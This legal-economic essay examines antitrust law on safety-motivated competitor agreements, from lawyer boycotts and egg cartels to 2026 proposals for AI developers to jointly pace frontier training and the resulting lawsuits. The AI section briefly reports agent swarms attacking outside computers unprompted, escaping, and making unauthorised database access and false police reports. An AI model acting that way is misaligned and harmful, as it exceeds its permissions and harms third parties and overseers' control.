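*Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher rates for representing poor defendants. An administrative judge at the FTC wanted to dismiss the case because the boycott had done no harm. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that poor defendants now had better lawyers, and that without the boycott the rates would not have risen until Congress acted. It still held the boycott unlawful, and it did not require the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power.

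The lawyers also argued that they had been seeking legislation, which competitors may lawfully do together. The Court answered that the boycott restrained trade whether or not any law followed. It repeated an earlier warning that companies could otherwise excuse joint output cuts as a way to publicize their industry's plight and "spur legislative action". The same reasoning would apply to AI developers who jointly stopped training in order to obtain a law.

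Both groups stood to earn more from their agreements. The lawyers compared themselves to black citizens in Mississippi whose boycott of white merchants the Constitution protected. The Court replied that those citizens had wanted equal treatment, not a special advantage. This distinction offers only a weak defence to competitors who expect to lose money by an agreement. The citizens were customers of the merchants, not their competitors, and rivals who cut output usually gain from higher prices even if they had another motive.

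The American ruling most favorable to a public welfare defense is probably *United States v. Brown University* (1993). A group of leading universities had agreed not to outbid each other with financial aid, which they said left more money for poor students. An appeals court applied the rule of reason and told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had opened the universities to more people. But wider access could count as a benefit to competition, since it gave more students a choice of university. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to treat college sport more leniently because of its social aims.

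### Fewer hens to a cage

The egg litigation was harder because the producers had adopted a standard rather than a quota. United Egg Producers, a trade group, ran a certification programme that gave each caged hen more room and banned backfilling (replacing hens that die). Buyers sued in 2008, claiming that the programme was meant to reduce the egg supply, and that producers had also slaughtered hens early and exported eggs below the market price to push up prices at home.

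Suppose a hen house holds 100,000 hens with 50 square inches each. If each hen must have 67, the house holds about 74,600. Healthier hens may lay more eggs, but they are unlikely to lay the 34% more needed to keep output level. The producer would have to build another house to maintain output, so the programme makes eggs more expensive to produce even though it doesn't limit how many a producer may sell.

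The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a decision to apply the rule of reason to the programme in *In re Processed Egg Products Antitrust Litigation* (2020), for three main reasons. The programme was not an express agreement to produce fewer eggs, since members could own as many hens and houses as they liked. Its effects were uncertain, because there was evidence that hens with more space laid more eggs and that the backfilling ban reduced disease. The supply of eggs had also grown during the alleged conspiracy. The court further held that each part of an alleged conspiracy may be assessed separately, so the buyers could not bring the programme under the per se rule by calling it part of a larger plan.

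The third reason is the weakest, since supply can grow and still be smaller than it would have been. The court's explanation of its choice also left out the rule that a producer could sell certified eggs only if all its hens met the standard. According to the buyers, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2015), the rule covered even affiliates outside the trade group. A producer therefore could not supply certified eggs to one customer and cheaper eggs to another. A label on a carton needs to describe only the hens that laid those eggs, so the rule is hard to justify as a way to keep labels honest. Carstensen (2023), in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs*, describes the whole scheme as a conspiracy to limit production.

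The welfare aim helped the producers only because it made the programme's purpose and effect less obvious. The court did not weigh hen welfare against egg prices. It confirmed that the per se rule does apply when competitors coordinate to raise prices.

### Three juries

Three groups of buyers took their claims to trial.

| Trial | Buyers | What the jury found |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A class of direct buyers of shell eggs | A conspiracy to reduce supply, but not an unreasonable restraint |
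| 2019 | Kroger, Safeway and other retailers | No conspiracy |
| 2023 | Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé | A conspiracy that harmed the buyers |

All three juries applied the rule of reason, so the legal test doesn't explain their different verdicts. The retailers argued on appeal that the questions put to their jury did not match the law, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this. Judge Steven Seeger of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the rule of reason to each alleged restraint in *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. v. United Egg Producers, Inc.* (2023), and the buyers still won.

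Juries do not give reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess. The buyers in the 2023 case had bought processed egg products instead of eggs in their shells, and the defendants were different too. The jury found that Cal-Maine Foods, which had settled the other cases, was among the participants, as Fortune (2023) reported. But the clearest difference between the first and third verdicts is over reasonableness. Two juries can honestly disagree about that after hearing weeks of evidence on hens, exports and prices, and this unpredictability is a drawback of the rule of reason.

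The 2023 verdict was also limited. The jury found harm from October 2004 to December 2008 but none from 2009 to 2012, according to Just Food. According to Jenner & Block, the buyers' law firm, the conspiracy the jury found had four components, including early slaughter and exports. The verdict therefore does not show that the welfare programme would have been unlawful by itself.

The jury awarded the buyers $17.8 million of the $25.4 million they wanted. Kraft's share was $12.83 million and Kellogg's was $3.22 million, according to Food Processing's *Jury Awards $17.8 Million to Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestle*. Seeger refused to set the verdict aside in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egg Producers, Trade Groups Denied Judgment in Conspiracy Case* (2024). That November he entered judgment for $43.6 million, about three times what the jury had awarded the buyers other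 than Kellogg, which had settled with Cal-Maine in 2019.

The defendants have not paid the judgment. Cal-Maine Foods says in its July 2026 annual report that it asked for a new trial in December 2024 and that the court suspended enforcement of the judgment while the defendants contest it. In July 2026 the buyers were still asking for an update on the post-trial motions, according to MLex's *Cal-Maine says US DOJ settlement doesn't justify lifting stay* (2026).

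Newer egg cases mostly concern price benchmarks instead. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued Cal-Maine and two other producers for allegedly manipulating those benchmarks, and settled with Cal-Maine without any admission of wrongdoing. Private suits that began in November 2025 make similar claims and also allege that producers restricted supply, particularly during the 2022 bird flu outbreak.

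### Washing machines and coal plants

In Europe a public benefit can count in favour of an agreement under Article 101(3). The best-known example is the European Commission's CECED decision of January 1999, named after the appliance makers' trade association. Producers and importers with more than 90% of European washing-machine sales agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers lost some of the cheapest machines, but the Commission estimated that lower electricity bills would make up for the extra purchase cost within nine to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they washed.

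The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from avoided pollution would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It thought this would give consumers a fair share of the benefit even if no individual buyer saved anything. Like the egg programme, the agreement set a product standard, and each company could sell as many efficient machines as it liked.

The Dutch coal case concerned capacity. In 2013 employers, unions, environmental groups and the government were negotiating a national energy agreement, under which electricity companies would together close five coal plants from the 1980s. The plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority examined the plan that September and compared its costs and benefits for electricity users:

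| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average rise in the wholesale electricity price, 2016–2021 | 0.9% |
| Cost to electricity users | €75 million a year |
| Value of lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles | €30 million a year |

The benefits covered only 40% of the cost, so the authority concluded that the plan would fail Article 101(3). It did not count the plants' carbon dioxide reductions as a benefit, because a European cap already limited total emissions. If the five plants stopped emitting, other companies could use the plants' unused allowances unless somebody cancelled them.

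The authority valued reductions in the other pollutants at what it would cost to achieve them by other means. This method is sensible when a government has already set a target, because closing the plants then saves the cost of meeting it another way. The method understates the benefit if the target is too weak.

The five plants closed anyway because the government raised the minimum efficiency for coal plants. Three had to shut by the start of 2016 and the other two by mid-2017. Electricity users presumably paid much the same, but a public body had made the decision, so competition law did not apply to it.

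### Benefits for people outside the market

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines contain a chapter on sustainability agreements, a term that covers animal welfare and human rights as well as the environment. It sorts benefits into three kinds:

- **Individual use value** is what buyers gain from using the product, such as a lower electricity bill.
- **Individual non-use value** is what buyers would willingly pay for the good the product does to others.
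- **Collective benefits** reach a wider group whether or not buyers care about them. They count only if the buyers substantially overlap with that group or belong to it, and only the part that reaches the buyers can offset the harm to them.

Suppose closing some power plants costs electricity users €50 million a year and saves people who live nearby €120 million in illness costs. If 30% of that saving goes to neighbours who buy electricity in this market, and users elsewhere get none of it, only €36 million counts against the €50 million cost. The agreement therefore fails, although society would gain €70 million.

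The guidelines use cotton to make the same point. Growing it with fewer chemicals helps people near the fields, but few of them buy the clothes in Europe, so the benefit can count only through what shoppers would pay for it. The Dutch authority had applied similar reasoning in 2015, when supermarkets and producers planned to sell only chicken raised to a higher standard. It gave the chickens' welfare no weight beyond what shoppers would pay for it. Shoppers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilo, but the measures cost €1.46, so the plan failed.

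On this approach, the Commission went too far in CECED when it suggested that benefits to society would be enough even if buyers gained nothing. The result could still stand, because if society gains seven times what buyers lose, buyers need only a seventh of that gain to be fully compensated.

Some countries are more lenient. Austria changed its cartel law in 2021 so that a substantial contribution to a sustainable or climate-neutral economy can satisfy the fair-share condition. British guidance from 2023 lets companies count the benefits of a climate agreement to all UK consumers, not only to their own customers.

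Motive can also matter earlier, under Article 101(1). Under the 2023 guidelines, an authority must examine an agreement's effects if the companies show that its main object is sustainability and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature. A sustainability label does not protect a disguised cartel. An agreement made solely to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty is unlikely to raise concerns.

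### The exception for legitimate aims

The Court of Justice has also held that some restrictions fall outside Article 101(1) because of their purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this limited competition, but held that the bar could reasonably think the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. Lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest and keep their clients' secrets, while accountants had different duties.

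In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged a doping ban. The Court held that anti-doping rules limit athletes' freedom to compete, but that this limit is inherent in keeping sport fair and is lawful if proportionate. Neither the bar association nor the sports authorities had to show that consumers benefited overall, which makes this exception much easier to meet than Article 101(3).

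For some years it was unclear whether the exception could save an agreement that was harmful by nature. In 2014 the Court applied the test to minimum charges for Italian road haulage, which Italy defended as a road-safety measure. The Court considered this defence but rejected it because nobody had shown how the charges would make roads safer, and limits on driving hours were a more direct remedy.

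The *European Superleague Company* ruling of December 2023 settled that the *Wouters* exception does not cover restrictions of competition by object, which leaves the parties only Article 101(3). The exception is for rules that pursue a legitimate aim and restrict competition as an unavoidable side effect. UEFA and FIFA, which govern European and world football, required prior approval for new competitions between clubs, had no transparent and objective criteria for giving it, and threatened to punish clubs and players who took part without it. The Court held that these rules restricted competition by object.

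This distinction makes sense, because otherwise companies could avoid the four conditions by naming a worthy purpose. It also means that most crisis cartels cannot use the easier route, because agreements to limit capacity are usually restrictions by object. Companies that agreed to close plants for safety reasons would have to argue that their agreement was not a restriction by object, or prove that their customers received a fair share of the benefit.

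### Harms that no buyer can price

The American rule is based on the idea that competition protects safety because buyers can choose safer products. This works reasonably well when the buyer bears the risk and can judge it, but badly when the victims are strangers, as when a developer wants a cheap design for a bridge that the developer may never drive over.

In the earlier example, where the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to make, many competitors would bring the price down to 20 and sell 80 units, while a perfect cartel would sell 40. Suppose each unit also does harm worth *h* to people outside the market. The best output for society is then 80 − *h*, and any other output causes a loss equal to half the square of the difference.

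| Harm per unit | Best output | Loss under competition | Loss under a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 450 |
| 20 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,800 | 200 |

If the harm exceeds 20, society does better with the cartel than with unregulated competition, so the objection to the American rule is correct in principle. But the cartel sells 40 units whatever the harm is, because that output is the most profitable. To tell a useful cartel from a damaging one, a judge would have to know *h*, and could not read it from any market price. The companies would supply most of the evidence and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm, as they do when they claim that their overcapacity is structural.

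The Dutch authority's work on the coal plants suggests that such balancing is possible. But the authority was weighing familiar pollutants, for which researchers had estimated costs and governments had set targets. A small chance of a very large disaster is much harder to value. If experts put the chance anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten, the expected harm varies by a factor of a hundred, so the outcome of the case depends on which estimate the authority uses.

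This is a good reason to leave the decision to a legislature or regulator, which can set a limit, apply it to everyone and change it later. That reason is weaker when no public body will act in time. The Supreme Court accepted that possibility in *Trial Lawyers* and condemned the boycott anyway. European law has a different gap. It gives an agreement the least credit when nearly all the people it protects are outside the market.

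## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the antitrust claims against them

In 2026 several leading AI developers said they were willing to slow down together for public safety. Six days after the most prominent proposal, four consumers sued the developers under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

### A conditional promise and a letter

By June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, had written that it would expect the company to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quoted the statement in a June 29 Lawfare article about the antitrust risk of a coordinated pause.

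The condition makes commercial sense because a developer that stops alone loses customers to those that carry on, while nobody falls behind if they all stop. It is also the kind of promise that worries competition authorities, because a company that will hold back only if its rivals do is offering them a deal. But until a rival accepts, there is no agreement for Section 1 to ban.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter carried little antitrust risk because the signatories could not commit their employers to anything, and even competitors may petition a government together.

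### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

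He called his remedy pacing, and wrote that it did not mean halting model training or technical progress. It had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
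3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to the second step. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the third step is a matter for governments. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

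Suppose each developer finishes a much better model every four months. If they all agree to pace their work by spending two more months on safety tests before starting the next model, customers would get two new models a year from each developer instead of three. Under a joint halt, they would get none. Pacing would harm customers less, but the companies would still be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

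Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". The aim is reasonable, because a company that expects to lose its market by being careful may not stay careful for long, but critics can quote the phrase against the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

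### What the other companies said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, responded favourably. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had too.

OpenAI also went beyond general support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

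### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The plaintiffs filed their class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18. They are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

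The plaintiffs allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public. Plaintiffs in most cartel cases have to search for evidence of an agreement, but these rely on executives' statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. As Stan describes their theory, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other companies' replies were the acceptance. Amodei also wrote in the essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs answer that no such waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

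The first of these inferences is weak, because a company that asks for permission before it acts is doing what the Supreme Court told the oil companies to do in *Socony*. Punishing the request would only discourage companies from asking. Altman's remark about not waiting is much more useful to the plaintiffs.

It is less clear what the companies agreed to. None of these statements sets a maximum rate of progress, a date or a penalty. Lehane confirmed that three companies had been working together, but they might have been sharing safety research or incident reports, which would not slow anyone down. He did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to rest mostly on Musk's public approval of the essay. At this stage, however, the plaintiffs only have to plausibly allege an agreement, as the consumers in the shale oil litigation did.

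A company can also stop training on its own without breaking Section 1. OpenAI had already done so for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). In late September, OpenAI announced a second pause because its agents had escaped again. The plaintiffs could argue that the second pause carried out the alleged agreement, but the new escape is an obvious alternative explanation.

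### The value of a slower subscription

The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown harms them by making paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Unlike the shale oil consumers, subscribers buy directly from the companies, so they can seek federal damages.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and the agreement causes a three-month delay in an improvement that would have been worth another $5 a month. The subscriber loses $15, and treble damages would be $45. For ten million subscribers, the damages would total $450 million. But the plaintiffs would have to prove both the length of the delay and the value of the improvement, which means estimating how good the unbuilt models would have been.

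Timing is a more immediate problem. If the companies made their agreement on September 12, it could hardly have delayed any product by September 18, so the request for an injunction is easier to justify than the request for damages. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, and the timing problem may be one reason why.

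The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both choices fit American case law, under which good motives do not excuse an antitrust violation and joint lobbying is generally protected. The plaintiffs also avoid having to argue to a jury that AI is safe.

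There seems to have been no ruling on the claims yet. The companies' most natural defence is that several executives publicly favoured a policy but nobody agreed to anything.

### The request for an exemption

Earlier in the year, before the essay appeared, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption had not become law when the consumers sued.

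Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies then approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay, which covers only certain safety conversations. Two companies may need some protection to exchange information about a dangerous behaviour in their models, but they can do so without agreeing to train less.

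FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had been sceptical from the start. On September 15, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits to development. The two requests can be consistent, because a regulator might take years to set up, and a company that thinks the danger is months away could honestly want an exemption in the meantime. But an exemption without a regulator lets the companies decide how much to slow down and for how long, much as industries wrote their own codes in 1933.

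The administration called the request "moat-digging", which implies that the leading companies want protection from newcomers. A slowdown would preserve their lead if its limits also bound the companies trying to catch up, but if only the leaders slowed down, those companies could close the gap. An exemption could also help the leaders by letting them design safety rules that only a large company can afford to follow.

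Critics of the industry's power were also unreceptive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and set out a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their position is closer to the administration's than their evident low opinion of it would suggest.

### What antitrust experts wanted instead

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. The Chamber had asked them whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

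Their reasons differed. One preferred direct regulation of AI, because the leading developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law. A third noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A fourth objected to agencies or courts weighing safety against lost competition at all, which it thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably ruled out. At least one was open to an exemption, and wanted either that or guidance for any explicit coordination.

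Several of the experts suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a plan. This would suit a specific proposal, such as a shared procedure for reporting incidents. It would not have prevented *Buist*, because the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Only a statute could reliably prevent such suits, and the experts trusted Congress even less than they trusted the agencies.

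General guidance is also scarce. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines but have not yet issued any.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories included all four companies sued in *Buist*, along with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

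- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The terms do not limit how fast anyone may train models, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

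A morally binding accord does not change antitrust law. The companies can cite it as evidence that the government wanted them to meet and discuss safety, which may help if someone challenges the meetings themselves. But if they used the meetings to agree on a pace of development, they would be in much the same position as the oil companies in *Socony*, which officials had also encouraged but Congress had not authorized to act.

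### Amodei's November proposals

By November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

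He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's earlier statement, unless one assumes that its condition, a verifiable pause by every developer near the frontier, will never be met.

The proposals are one executive's outline of a bill, so they give companies no legal protection. If Congress enacted them, the law would require each company to slow down, and the companies would not need an agreement. Anthropic said it had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, which it can do alone without an exemption. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

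Some of the same companies are now being sued for the opposite reason. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court, seeking an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

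A company could satisfy both groups of plaintiffs by deciding on its own to be more careful. If the California court ordered all five companies to take the same precautions, they could all comply at once without any agreement among themselves.

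## A joint halt on frontier training compared with a crisis cartel

Suppose four AI developers, which together train nearly all frontier models, sign a contract on 1 January. None of them will start a training run above a stated amount of computation until 1 July, and an outside auditor with access to their data centres will check compliance. The contract does not mention prices, models already on sale or runs already under way. None of the public statements at issue in *Buist* goes this far, but an effective joint halt would probably resemble this one.

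### What the halt restricts

If each developer normally starts a large training run every January and July, and a run takes three months and testing another two, new models reach customers every June and December. Customers would not notice a six-month halt until June. The model due then would arrive in December, the one due in December would arrive the following June, and customers would stay one model behind until the developers caught up. If each new model is worth $5 a month more to a subscriber than the last, the subscriber would lose $60 a year while the gap lasts. The developers would probably close part of the gap, because their researchers could spend the six months improving their methods on smaller runs.

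Some customers may be better off during the halt. A developer that normally uses 30% of its computing power for large training runs and 50% to serve customers could use the full 80% to serve customers, an increase of 60%. It might then raise usage limits or cut prices.

The halt is probably most accurately described as an agreement to delay improvements in quality. It does not reduce capacity, because the chips stay in place and training can start again the day it ends. Whether it restricts output depends on how the product is defined. Output may well rise if the product is answers from AI models, but it stops for half a year if the product is new frontier models.

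A customer who pays $20 for a worse model than competition would have supplied is in much the same economic position as one who pays more for the same model. The *Buist* plaintiffs rely on this point when they treat progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" as the harm to consumers (complaint quoted in Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

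A halt would delay new models rather than cut the supply of existing ones, and that difference might matter a little legally. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, defines output restrictions as agreements to limit the "production, development, or availability" of products, which would cover the halt. But the leading American cases concern quantities of existing products, such as televised games and lysine. Courts have dealt much less with agreements to improve a product more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, but the companies settled, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied.

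### The halt beside five earlier cuts

| | Demand | How long the cut lasts | Payments | Effect on price | Who bears the harm avoided | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian coal, 1932 | Far below capacity | Open-ended, but no mine closes | None for idle mines | Unknown, since the case came before any sales | Producers | Nobody, though the trial court could reopen the case |
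| Gasoline, 1935–36 | Rising | About a year, and no refinery closes | Large refiners buy the surplus | Spot price up 1.25 cents, partly for other reasons | Refiners | The companies themselves |
| Irish beef, 2002 | Expected to decline | Plants close, and their land stays out of beef for five years | Stayers pay goers | None, since the scheme never went ahead | Processors | The processors' own society |
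| Synthetic fibres, 1982–85 | Falling | Plants close for good | Fines for excess capacity in an earlier version | Unmeasured | Producers and their workers | European Commission, by exemption |
| European steel, 1980–88 | Falling | Until the quotas end | Fines to the Commission | Unclear | Producers and their workers | European Commission, by order |
| Training halt | Rising fast | Six months, though later models slip too | None | Perhaps lower at first, later higher for a given quality | Mainly the public | A private auditor |

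A joint halt on frontier training lacks the usual economic case for a crisis cartel, because AI developers have no idle plant to close and so would save no upkeep. Its purpose also differs from that of the other five schemes, which protected sellers from losses.

The main advantage of a joint halt is that it doesn't permanently remove capacity. The developers can resume in July if the danger proves exaggerated, whereas a slaughterhouse closed under a crisis cartel stays shut. However, the effects on competition could outlast the halt, as they did when the Hawaiian airlines' fares stayed high after their permission to coordinate had expired. The auditor could reduce that risk by telling each developer only whether the others had complied, not how much computing power they had or when they planned to release a model.

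The four developers would also have reason to argue over the start date before signing, because one that finished a run just before January would have the best model on the market for an extra six months.

### A race and a war of attrition

In a war of attrition, each firm wants the other to leave the market. The contest ends when one does, so an agreement only settles which firm leaves and how much it is paid. In the AI race, one developer's exit does not remove the danger, because the others keep training. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Anthropic Institute's comment that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

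Two developers might each face a choice between training and stopping. A developer that trains while the other stops earns *x*, which is its profit less its own share of the expected damage from an accident.

| | B stops | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B *x* |
| A trains | A *x*, B 10 | A 40, B 40 |

If *x* is 50, each developer would rather stop than train, provided the other stops too, so they need only an auditor to assure each that the other has stopped. If *x* is 70, each would rather train whatever the other does. They would then need penalties as well, because an auditor can only report cheating. The first case fits the Anthropic Institute's statement that it would expect the company to pause if others verifiably did. Askell and others, whom Felstead also quotes, describe the second, in which each developer believes it is in its interest to defect.

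The developers do differ from firms in a war of attrition, but the contrast makes them look slightly too good, because the lysine makers were also willing to hold back only if the others did. Their table would have looked like the one with *x* at 70, except that the gain from holding back together would have come from higher prices instead of fewer accidents. Even with all the figures, a judge would need to know where the extra 20 came from to tell a safety pact from a cartel.

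The two cases differ in what they require legally. If assurance is enough, the developers may not need a contract. Each could stop, let outsiders publicly verify that it had, and start again if the others did not follow. As Felstead notes, American courts do not treat mere parallel conduct by a few competitors as an agreement. But a court could infer an agreement from a series of public offers and replies, as the *Buist* plaintiffs are asking one to do.

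Outsiders are a problem for an ordinary cartel because they profit from it, but they would defeat the purpose of a training halt. A fifth developer that is four months behind in January and keeps training at the same rate will be two months ahead by July. The Anthropic Institute warned that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. A halt therefore needs almost every frontier developer to join, including those abroad, which makes it harder to defend under competition law.

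### The halt under Section 1

A plaintiff would have no trouble proving an agreement, since the four signed one. Most of the argument would be about which test applies.

The straightforward argument for the per se rule is that four competitors have promised not to make something, and the promise serves no joint product. After the lysine ruling, they cannot defend it by arguing that better models will arrive eventually or that sales are growing. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats a joint refusal to produce certain products as usually illegal per se.

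The developers would reply that nobody can predict the effect of a halt without a trial, because the supply of AI services might grow during it. The court applied the rule of reason to the egg producers' programme partly because its effects were uncertain. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar type of arrangement. These arguments have merit, but the egg programme let each producer keep as many hens as it liked, whereas the halt allows no large new training runs.

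The institute's paper also considers whether AI developers could benefit from the greater leniency that some Supreme Court opinions have shown towards professions that regulate themselves. That argument would be difficult for four companies whose contract protects their own positions, especially as the engineers lost their case. Attaching the halt to a joint research project would not help much either. State attorneys general have urged the federal agencies to make clear that a restraint does not become acceptable merely because it accompanies a lawful collaboration, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. The four companies would have to show that the halt was necessary for the research.

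A court would probably apply the per se rule, though this is far from certain. The developers would probably lose under the rule of reason too. The plaintiffs could point to delayed models and to the developers' control of nearly the whole frontier. The main benefit of the halt would be safety, which a court cannot weigh against lost competition under *Professional Engineers*.

The developers could try to present safety as a product feature, since customers presumably prefer AI agents that do not break into other people's computers. But if customers will pay for that, each developer has a reason to supply it alone. If they won't, because the victims are mostly strangers, competition law doesn't recognise the benefit. The developers would need something like a safety improvement that customers value but that no company can achieve without the others' restraint.

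### Felstead's argument and the best reply

Felstead's 2026 article on the pause argues that the features that would make a pause work would also be evidence against its members. Developers will not trust each other without commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for cheating. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but it would not reassure the developers.

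Felstead then considers the position of a developer's chief lawyer. A court might eventually accept a closely monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but the company could still face years of litigation, treble damages and follow-on class actions. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against a pause that a court would have allowed.

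The best reply to Felstead's dilemma is that proving an agreement exists doesn't prove it is unlawful. Most joint ventures have detailed contracts, and many have auditors. Verification doesn't limit anyone's output, and precise terms could help the developers under the rule of reason by showing that the limit is narrow and temporary. The dilemma is therefore acute only under the per se rule, where proving the agreement is nearly enough to prove the violation. This reply is correct, but it does little to help the lawyer, because the developers would have to sign before they knew which rule a court would apply.

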